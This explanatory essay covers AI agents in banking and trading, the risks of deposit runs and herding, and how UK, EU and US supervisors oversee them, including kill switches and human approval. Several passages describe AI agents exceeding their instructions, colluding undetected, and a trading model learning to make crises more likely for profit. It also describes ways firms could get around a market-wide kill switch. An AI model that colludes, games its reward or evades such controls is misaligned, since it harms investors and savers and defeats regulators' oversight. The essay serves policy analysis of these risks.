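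There is little evidence of harm so far. News reports in October described agents that contacted call centres or seemed to go beyond their instructions, but Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed reports of customers losing money. Morgan Stanley blocked outside agents although it had seen no rogue agents on its systems. Schwab, which has millions of customers, blocks only 10 to 20 attempts a week by agents to move money. These are real attempts, not test payments, but Schwab may miss some agents that log in as customers.

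The banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out, because agents could move customers' money to competitors. JPMorgan is testing its own tool, Smart Cash, which forecasts a customer's needs and moves money to earn more interest, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026). Customers might reasonably object that only the bank's own software may do this, but the bank can reply that it can test, limit and switch off its own tool, but not thousands of outside agents.

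Some banks have also changed who bears the risk. Under Chase's terms from January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does. Wells Fargo's terms from 24 November 2026 treat every transaction by an agent as authorised by the customer.

These terms may have less effect than they appear to, because US law does not let banks use contracts to take away customers' rights under Regulation E. If an agent merely exceeds its instructions, Regulation E probably puts the loss on the customer even without these terms. The terms matter more if a criminal has stolen the login from the agent, or if the customer has told the bank to stop accepting the agent's payments. In both cases, though, the customer would have a good argument that the terms conflict with the law.

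That second protection works only if the bank can shut the agent out. National Law Review suggests staff should record the agent's name and provider, and banks should be able to change the customer's login details on request.

A compromise would be to give agents their own keys with narrow permissions, for example to read balances and pay bills of up to £100. International Business Times UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* reports that Bank of America's chief executive wants a person to approve any money that leaves an account, and that the bank is working on rules for who is liable. US rules on access are also unsettled. A 2024 regulation would have required banks to share account data free of charge with services that customers choose, but a court blocked its enforcement and the regulator is rewriting it.

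### How agents could speed up withdrawals

Banks lend out most of the money that customers deposit, so they cannot repay everyone at once. They rely on most customers leaving their money where it is, even when it could earn more elsewhere. According to National Law Review, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warns that agents could change this. US current accounts pay about 0.1 per cent interest on average, while alternatives pay between 3.3 and 5 per cent. By one estimate, such a change could cost banks $47 billion a year.

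At first this would mainly reduce banks' profits. A household earning 0.1 per cent on $10,000 would earn another $390 a year at 4 per cent. Its bank would have to pay more interest or find the money elsewhere. Savers would benefit, but loans could become more expensive.

The danger of a run comes later, once agents have moved a lot of money to whichever banks pay most. A saver gains

balance × difference in interest rates

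per year by moving, and it is worth moving if this exceeds the cost of doing so. If a rival bank offers 4.1 per cent instead of 4, someone with $10,000 would gain $10 a year. Few people would fill in a form for that, but an agent could move the money at almost no cost.

Suppose a bank has $10 billion of deposits, of which agents manage $2 billion, and $1.5 billion in cash. Its rival raises its rate by a tenth of a percentage point:

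| How the $2 billion leaves | Withdrawn on the first day | When the cash runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Agents all move within a day | $2 billion | First day |
| A tenth of the money leaves each day | $200 million | Eighth day |
| Agents move only for a gain of at least half a percentage point | Nothing | Never |

In the first case the bank must quickly find another $500 million. If it cannot borrow, it has to sell bonds or loans, perhaps at a loss, which can start a fire sale and alarm other depositors. With a week's warning, it could raise its own rate or arrange a loan. The money usually ends up at another bank, so the banking system may have enough cash, but the bank that lost the money still needs a willing lender.

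Even without AI, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in a single day in March 2023, and the bank expected another $100 billion to leave the next. Most of those deposits exceeded the limit of US deposit insurance, so their owners had good reason to fear losing them. Agents could make this kind of flight even faster, and a false report about a bank could set it off, as invented headlines did with the share-trading agents in Wang and Saxena's simulation.

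Deposit insurance would help less against agents that move money to earn more interest. It removes the fear of losing money if the bank fails, but an insured customer still gains by moving to a better rate. Notice periods, early withdrawal fees and daily transfer limits would slow withdrawals made for either reason, but they would also make it harder for people to reach their own savings.

FinRegLab lists liquidity runs as a risk if many agents react to the same signal at once. The banks' restrictions reduce this risk for now, because an agent that can only read balances cannot withdraw money. But it can still tell thousands of customers on the same morning that another bank pays more interest, and they can then quickly move their money themselves on their phones.

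## Oversight: what the Bank of England and other supervisors can and cannot control

A bank can protect itself by blocking outside agents, but it cannot see whether agents at other firms are about to make the same trade. In the UK, the Financial Policy Committee (FPC) at the Bank of England monitors risks to the financial system as a whole and can recommend action to the authorities that supervise individual firms, including the FCA.

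### Early warnings and the charge of "wait and see"

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the FPC, raised concerns about "deep trading agents" in a May 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024). These agents work partly on their own, and human traders may not fully understand them. According to Global Trading's article of the same name, Hall thought they could collude without detection or make shocks worse. He also warned heads of trading that they would be responsible if anything went wrong.

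That October, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, saw no need yet to change its technology-neutral approach, according to Slaughter and May's *New winds blowing*. Technology-neutral rules apply to a firm the same way whatever software it uses.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) set out its view in *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025). It chose four areas to watch: banks' and insurers' use of AI in their main decisions, AI in financial markets, dependence on a few AI suppliers, and cyberattacks. In markets, it worried that firms using the same models or data would take similar positions and then all sell in a crisis, even if each managed its own risks well.

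The Committee also described a less familiar danger, that a trading model might learn to make crises more likely because it earns more in them. Suppose a model earns £1 million in a calm month and £5 million in a crisis. If its own trades raise the chance of a crisis from 5 to 10 per cent, its expected profit rises from £1.2 million to £1.4 million. Training on profit alone would reinforce those trades, even if nobody at the firm had thought of this strategy. The Committee said more autonomous models might behave this way, but did not claim to have observed it.

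The Committee also saw possible benefits. Better risk management could keep indebted firms from having to sell in a crisis, and more customised portfolios could make investors' holdings less alike. It decided to collect more information before considering further measures. One reason for caution was that about half the firms in the Bank's 2024 survey said they only partly understood the AI they used.

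In October 2025 Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time. If the Bank found a problem, it would tend to speak to the firms first, then regulators, according to Les Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

In January 2026 the MPs accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach and called for AI-specific stress tests. They also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties" by the end of the year. Designation would let regulators oversee the services these companies sell to banks, even though the companies are not financial firms.

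Breeden rejected the charge on 1 April 2026 in her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She listed surveys, round tables, guidance on managing models, work with the AI Security Institute (a UK government body that tests AI models) and simulations of herding. She agreed that stress tests could be useful, but described adding AI scenarios to the Bank's existing tests instead of creating a separate one. The Treasury had not yet designated any critical third party, although the rules had been ready since November 2024. EU supervisors had designated 19 technology companies in November 2025 under a similar law.

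The letter shows that the Bank had been active, mostly in gathering information and encouraging good practice. It contains no new limits on what a trading agent may do. Whether this counts as "wait and see" depends on how soon such limits will be needed.

The FPC published its latest judgement on the same day. Breeden's summary was that financial firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk, but that the risk was likely to grow, potentially fast, because firms planned to use more of this AI. The Committee asked the Bank and the FCA to do further work on agents in payments and financial markets.

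### Breeden's questions about kill switches and human approval

In June 2026, at a European Central Bank conference in Sintra, Breeden went further than she had in 2024. She said in *Agents of change* (2026) that the question was now whether the system can observe and contain what models do, as well as whether firms can use them well. She asked whether markets might need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop market-wide trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She did not propose a design or say that the Bank had decided to build one.

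She also doubted that a person could realistically approve every action an agent takes. A rough calculation supports her. The London Stock Exchange is open for eight and a half hours a day, so an agent deciding every four minutes would make about 127 decisions a day. A supervisor responsible for 20 such agents would have 12 seconds for each decision, without a break, and would approve most of them without real scrutiny. Approval is more practical for a few large or unusual trades, but herding can arise entirely from small, ordinary ones.

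Breeden also raised the possibility that developers could include the public interest in the goals they give agents. For example, an agent's score could be its profit minus a third of the losses its trades cause to others. A trade that earns £1,000 but costs other investors £6,000 would then score −£1,000, so the agent would not make it. Those losses would be difficult to measure before the trade. If only one firm adopted such a score, it would also give up profits to its rivals, so the score would probably have to be compulsory.

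The Bank, the BIS and the Bundesbank are using a joint simulation, Project Logos, to study which features of agents make them herd. Breeden said this work could also explore public-interest goals and market-wide kill switches.

### The warnings of November 2026

By November, British officials had become more specific. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports Hall's view that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity.

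The FPC's assessment followed on 26 November in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). Business Quarter reports that the FPC still considered agents to be in limited use in systemically important functions, but wanted safeguards to grow with the agents' authority and independence. The Committee also warned that agents could move deposits and investments faster, leaving less time to deal with a shortage of cash. This could happen even if every agent did what its owner intended.

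The Committee called for clear rules on liability when agents make mistakes or are defrauded, according to HeadTopics' *Bank of England warnt vor Risiken autonomer KI in der Finanzstabilität*. Firms will also have to establish which agent started a transaction, whom it represented and what it was allowed to do.

The Bank's report also covered a more immediate concern than agents, the borrowing that pays for AI data centres. According to Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, the largest builders were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026. If investors lost confidence in AI companies, the resulting fall in share prices would harm the financial system whether or not AI agents were trading.

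The FCA has relied on its existing rules. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told MPs in October that it was not asking for new powers over AI, Legal 500 reports. On 24 November it published guidance on agents, which Infosecurity Magazine describes in *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. Senior managers must take reasonable steps to understand the risks of the AI in their part of the business, and they remain responsible even if the agent comes from an outside supplier. Firms must show that they can control their systems "in real time and in stress situations". The FCA can fine firms that break its rules, ban individuals from regulated work or prosecute.

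The FCA also plans two changes that would help it monitor AI use across firms. Legal 500 reports that the FCA will work with industry and AI developers on a framework for identifying agents and recording the authority people have given them, and will extend its incident reporting to serious AI failures and near misses. If a limit blocks an agent's order for a million shares because the model misread "10,000", the firm loses nothing and would normally have no reason to tell anyone. If it reports the error, the FCA can warn other firms that use the same model. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, has also called for better incident reporting and for more testing of AI models before and after release, according to LBC's *Overvaluing AI stocks may cause 'bubble' to burst*.

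### International practices and the rules in Europe and the United States

Bailey chairs the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. In 2026 the board drew up 12 practices for the responsible use of AI. Business Quarter reports that they cover areas including management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. The practices are not law, so their effect depends on national supervisors. The four areas named concern how a firm runs its own AI, so a firm could manage all four well and still sell at the same moment as everyone else.

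EU law has more detailed rules on algorithmic trading, under a directive known as MiFID II that took effect in 2018. The rules cover any program that decides, with little or no human involvement, such things as whether to trade, when, at what price or how much. An AI agent fits that definition. Investment firms that use such programs must:

- tell their regulator that they do so
- test the programs before using them
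- block orders that are too large or too far from the market price
- monitor trading live, with alerts within five seconds of a problem
- have a kill switch that can immediately cancel all their outstanding orders

Under EU rules, exchanges must be able to halt trading when prices move sharply, and their members must mark orders that come from an algorithm and identify the algorithm. The UK kept largely the same requirements after leaving the EU.

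The EU's AI Act adds little to the regulation of trading. Its strictest duties apply to a list of "high-risk" uses, which includes judging whether a person is creditworthy and pricing life and health insurance, but not trading shares. An agent that only trades is therefore not subject to the Act's human oversight and record-keeping requirements for high-risk systems. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also assess "systemic risks", but the Act defines these as large-scale harms to things like public health, safety or fundamental rights, and the definition was not designed to cover fire sales.

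In the United States, the main protections are the SEC's market access rule and the trading halts adopted after 2010, which apply to AI agents as they do to older programs. US regulators have twice proposed more specific rules and then dropped them. In 2015 the CFTC proposed making some automated traders register and, in the original version, keep their source code available for inspection. It dropped the proposal in 2020 and adopted three general principles for futures exchanges instead. In 2023 the SEC proposed rules for brokers and advisers whose predictive software puts the firm's interests ahead of its customers', and withdrew them in June 2025. CFTC staff reminded firms in December 2024 that existing rules apply when they use AI.

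Some US officials share the British concerns. In November 2026 Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned that AI could cause herding, manipulate markets and speed up bank runs, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. But the Federal Reserve supervises banks, not stock or futures exchanges, so it could not introduce most of the controls needed in a trading crash.

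### Which controls catch which failures

The table rates seven controls against five kinds of failure. The ratings are judgements, not measurements, based on the earlier cases and on how each control works.

| Control | One faulty agent | Herding | Collusion | False data | Private traders outside supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits checked before each trade | Strong | Little | None | Some | Some |
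| A firm's kill switch | Strong | Little | None | Some | None |
| Exchange halts | Little | Some | None | Some | Some |
| Market-wide AI kill switch | Little | Some | None | Some | Little |
| Human approval | Some | Little | Little | Some | None |
| Agent identification | Some | Some | Some | Little | Little |
| Monitoring of shared models | Little | Some | Little | Some | Little |

Current rules deal best with a single faulty agent. Limits outside the model would have stopped Knight Capital's orders early, and they would work just as well on an AI agent. They would not stop an agent that makes bad trades of a permitted size. A kill switch does not undo completed trades, so the firm also has to notice the fault quickly. A market-wide halt is of little use against a single faulty agent, because a firm can lose a very large sum before overall share prices have moved far enough to trigger it.

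These limits don't stop herding because no single order looks wrong. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, each agent sold just 300 shares. A firm could use its kill switch, but it cannot tell that hundreds of other agents are selling too, and if it could, it might prefer to sell before them. Exchange halts give buyers time to arrive but start only after prices have fallen.

Monitoring shared models is the only control in the table that could reveal likely herding before it happens. This would take more than a list of suppliers, as the market simulations showed. A regulator could give the same 50 imaginary events to the agents of every large firm and record whether each agent would buy, sell or wait. If agents managing 80 per cent of the money covered by the test would sell on the same unconfirmed report, the regulator would have found a weakness without learning any firm's full strategy. The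 regulator would need to repeat the test often, because a supplier can change a model overnight.

None of the seven controls stops collusion as it happens. Programs that have learned to collude by trading cautiously send valid orders at plausible prices, and laws that depend on intent are hard to apply to them. Identifying agents would at least let investigators see which program placed each order. Investigators could then test whether that program punishes rivals for competing, as Dou and colleagues did in their simulation.

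When an agent acts on false data, limits reduce the loss and halts allow time to check the news, but neither establishes whether the news is true. A person with 12 seconds to approve a sale would probably be looking at the same false headline as the agent. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the measure that worked best against a fake headline was checking for a second source. The table omits this measure because it is a feature of the agent that supervisors do not now control, although they could require it.

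Most of the rules apply to firms, so private traders are the largest gap in oversight. A person who runs a trading agent at home is usually not an investment firm under EU or UK law and has no senior manager for the FCA to hold responsible. The broker's checks still apply, but they mainly test whether the customer can pay and whether the order size is plausible. Brokers could close part of the gap by giving each agent its own API key, separate from its owner's login. They could then count the agents, see which ones trade alike and switch off a faulty one without locking its owner out. This would not cover people who trade through crypto exchanges abroad or let an agent use their own login.

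### Who could stop every AI agent at once

A market-wide kill switch is the most drastic control in the table. Several organisations could in principle operate one, but each has only part of the information or power it would need.

| Who might trigger it | What they could stop | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| An exchange | Orders on its own market | Agents can go on trading elsewhere |
| A regulator such as the FCA | Trading by the firms it supervises | It would need live data from every market and a decision within minutes |
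| An AI developer | Every agent that runs on its hosted models | It cannot see what the agents own or owe, or stop models that people run on their own computers |
| Payment companies | The agents' access to new money | Agents can go on trading with money already in the account |

*Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, argues that withdrawing access to networks such as Visa or SWIFT could act as a "de facto 'kill switch'", because AI systems cannot act on a meaningful scale without financial access. It also suggests compulsory registration of agents. Withdrawing access could stop an agent that repeatedly makes fraudulent purchases, but it might not stop one that is selling shares it already owns during a crash, because that agent does not need to pay anyone.

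The FPC itself would be too slow to operate a switch. It is required to meet only four times a year and works largely through recommendations, whereas the simulated agents crashed the market within one four-minute decision cycle. The switch would therefore have to trigger automatically, or the FPC would have to authorise someone else in advance to use it.

Identifying which orders to stop is just as hard. The markers required in Europe show that an order came from an algorithm, but not whether that algorithm was a language model, a learning program or a set of fixed rules, or whether algorithms at two firms run on the same model. Stopping every algorithm that uses AI would be far too broad. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, estimated in 2023 that 80 to 100 per cent of the trading algorithms at the firms it studied already used machine learning.

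A regulator might try to identify faulty agents by their behaviour. If 50 of 1,000 trading agents run on a faulty model, a test that catches 90 per cent of the faulty agents and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others would stop 45 faulty agents and about 48 sound ones. Firms could also get around a switch that stops agents from trading by having an agent pass its decision to an ordinary program, or to an employee who places the trade.

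### What happens to hedges and liquidity when the switch fires

Suppose a fund's agent buys £10 million of bank shares and is about to sell £10 million of index futures to hedge against a general fall in the market. If the switch fires between the two trades, the fund holds the shares without the hedge. A 5 per cent fall in both the market and the shares would cost it £500,000, which the hedge would have covered. Many firms could be in this position at once, because programs build and adjust large hedges through many small trades.

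In a crash, a rule that let agents reduce their positions but not add to them would let sellers through and block new buyers, because most investors own shares and reduce their positions by selling. The rule would, however, allow an agent that had bet on a fall to close its bet.

The switch can help or harm the market, depending on whether the agents are buying or selling. Suppose traders want to sell 100,000 shares in the next minute but buy only 80,000, leaving 20,000 without a buyer.

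| | Shares for sale | Shares wanted | Shares without a buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch fires | 100,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| After, if agents were selling 50,000 and buying 10,000 | 50,000 | 70,000 | None |
| After, if agents were selling 30,000 and buying 50,000 | 70,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 |

The switch reduces the pressure only if the agents it stops are selling more than they are buying. In the last row, it doubles the shortage of buyers. That could happen if agents had become important market makers, or if they bought after sharp falls, as Gemini's agents sometimes did in Wang and Saxena's tests. The balance between the agents' buying and selling can also change from one minute to the next, so the operator would need to know it when using the switch.

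Switching the agents back on is also risky, because they would all return at once with orders that had built up while they were off. An auction like the one after the five-second pause in 2010 could match many of these orders at a single price. Readmitting the agents in groups would spread out the rest.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

A trading halt can speed up the selling it is meant to stop, as happened in China in January 2016. A new circuit breaker, in force from the start of that year, would stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, fell by 5 per cent. If the index fell by 7 per cent, the market would close for the day.

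On 4 January, the first trading day, the index's fall reached 5 per cent shortly after 1:10 p.m. and trading stopped. About six minutes after trading restarted, the fall reached 7 per cent. On 7 January the first halt came about 12 minutes after the market opened. The fall reached 7 per cent after only about two more minutes of trading, and the market closed before 10 a.m. The authorities suspended the circuit breaker that evening, after four trading days.

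The usual explanation is the magnet effect, which the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam had described in theory in 1994. Investors who fear that a halt will trap them sell early, and their sales push the price towards the level that triggers it. If *p* is the chance of a halt, *L* the further loss an investor expects if trapped, and *c* the cost of selling now at a poor price, it pays to sell at once when

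*p* × *L* > *c*.

If an investor expects to lose 5 per cent by being trapped in a halt, and selling beforehand costs 1 per cent, the investor is better off selling once the chance of a halt exceeds 20 per cent. Each sale raises that chance for everyone else. After the first halt in China, a further fall of only two percentage points would stop trading until the next day, so the chance of being trapped was high.

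Prices fell partly because of the circuit breaker, but also because investors were worried about weak manufacturing figures, a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders. Chinese rules made the falls worse by preventing people from selling shares on the day they bought them, which discouraged buying between the two halts. Nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without the circuit breaker.

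Halts do not always have this effect. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the S&P 500 fell by 7 per cent and triggered a 15-minute halt on four days. It did not reach the second level, 13 per cent, on any of them. The much wider gap between the levels may have helped, and US investors knew that even a second halt would last only 15 minutes.

A kill switch for AI agents could have a stronger magnet effect than the Chinese halt. It would stop only some traders, so an agent's owner would fear being locked in while others kept selling. Developers could program agents to sell as the trigger approached, or a learning program could discover this strategy by itself. Keeping the trigger secret would make it harder to anticipate, but firms could not then plan hedges around it. Freezing each agent separately after unusual losses would avoid a single trigger level that everyone watches, although a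 common shock could still freeze many agents together.

### The case for keeping technology-neutral rules

Supporters of the present approach argue that regulators should care about the harm a program does, not how it works. A duplicated order does the same damage whether a language model or an old piece of code produced it. Rules that mention AI would also encourage firms to relabel their software and subject older programs to looser rules for no good reason. Holding senior managers responsible gives the people who know the systems best a strong reason to control them.

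Early rules could also be wrong. If regulators had written a rule around the language models of 2024, it would have been based on systems that firms soon replaced. Simulations still disagree about whether agents make markets more or less stable, and the October survey showed that few UK firms use agents to trade. A rule would do immediate harm if it discouraged a bank from using AI to detect fraud or a fund from using it to manage risk. Banks and insurers supported the current framework in the Bank's round tables, as Breeden notes, although firms seldom ask for stricter rules.

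These arguments are strong for failures that begin and end inside one firm. They are weaker for herding, because a manager can take every reasonable step and still run an agent that sells along with everyone else's. The FCA might find no one at fault after a crash caused by herding. Making managers responsible for outcomes that depend on their rivals' secret strategies would be unfair and would not help them prevent such crashes.

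The cost of waiting depends on how likely a crash is. Suppose a rule costs firms £50 million a year and halves the chance of a crash that would cost the economy £2 billion. The rule is worth having if the chance of a crash without it is above 5 per cent a year. Nobody can estimate the chance that precisely, which favours measures that cost little and are easy to withdraw, such as labelling orders from AI agents, reporting near misses and testing how agents respond to the same events. None of these restricts what an agent may do.

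They would also help regulators introduce stricter rules sooner if these became necessary. After the crash of May 2010, US exchanges began a trial of simple trading pauses within weeks, but the Limit Up-Limit Down rules did not start until April 2013. Regulators designing those rules had detailed records of who had traded what. After a crash caused by AI agents, today's records would show which firms' algorithms had sold, but not which of those algorithms ran on the same model.
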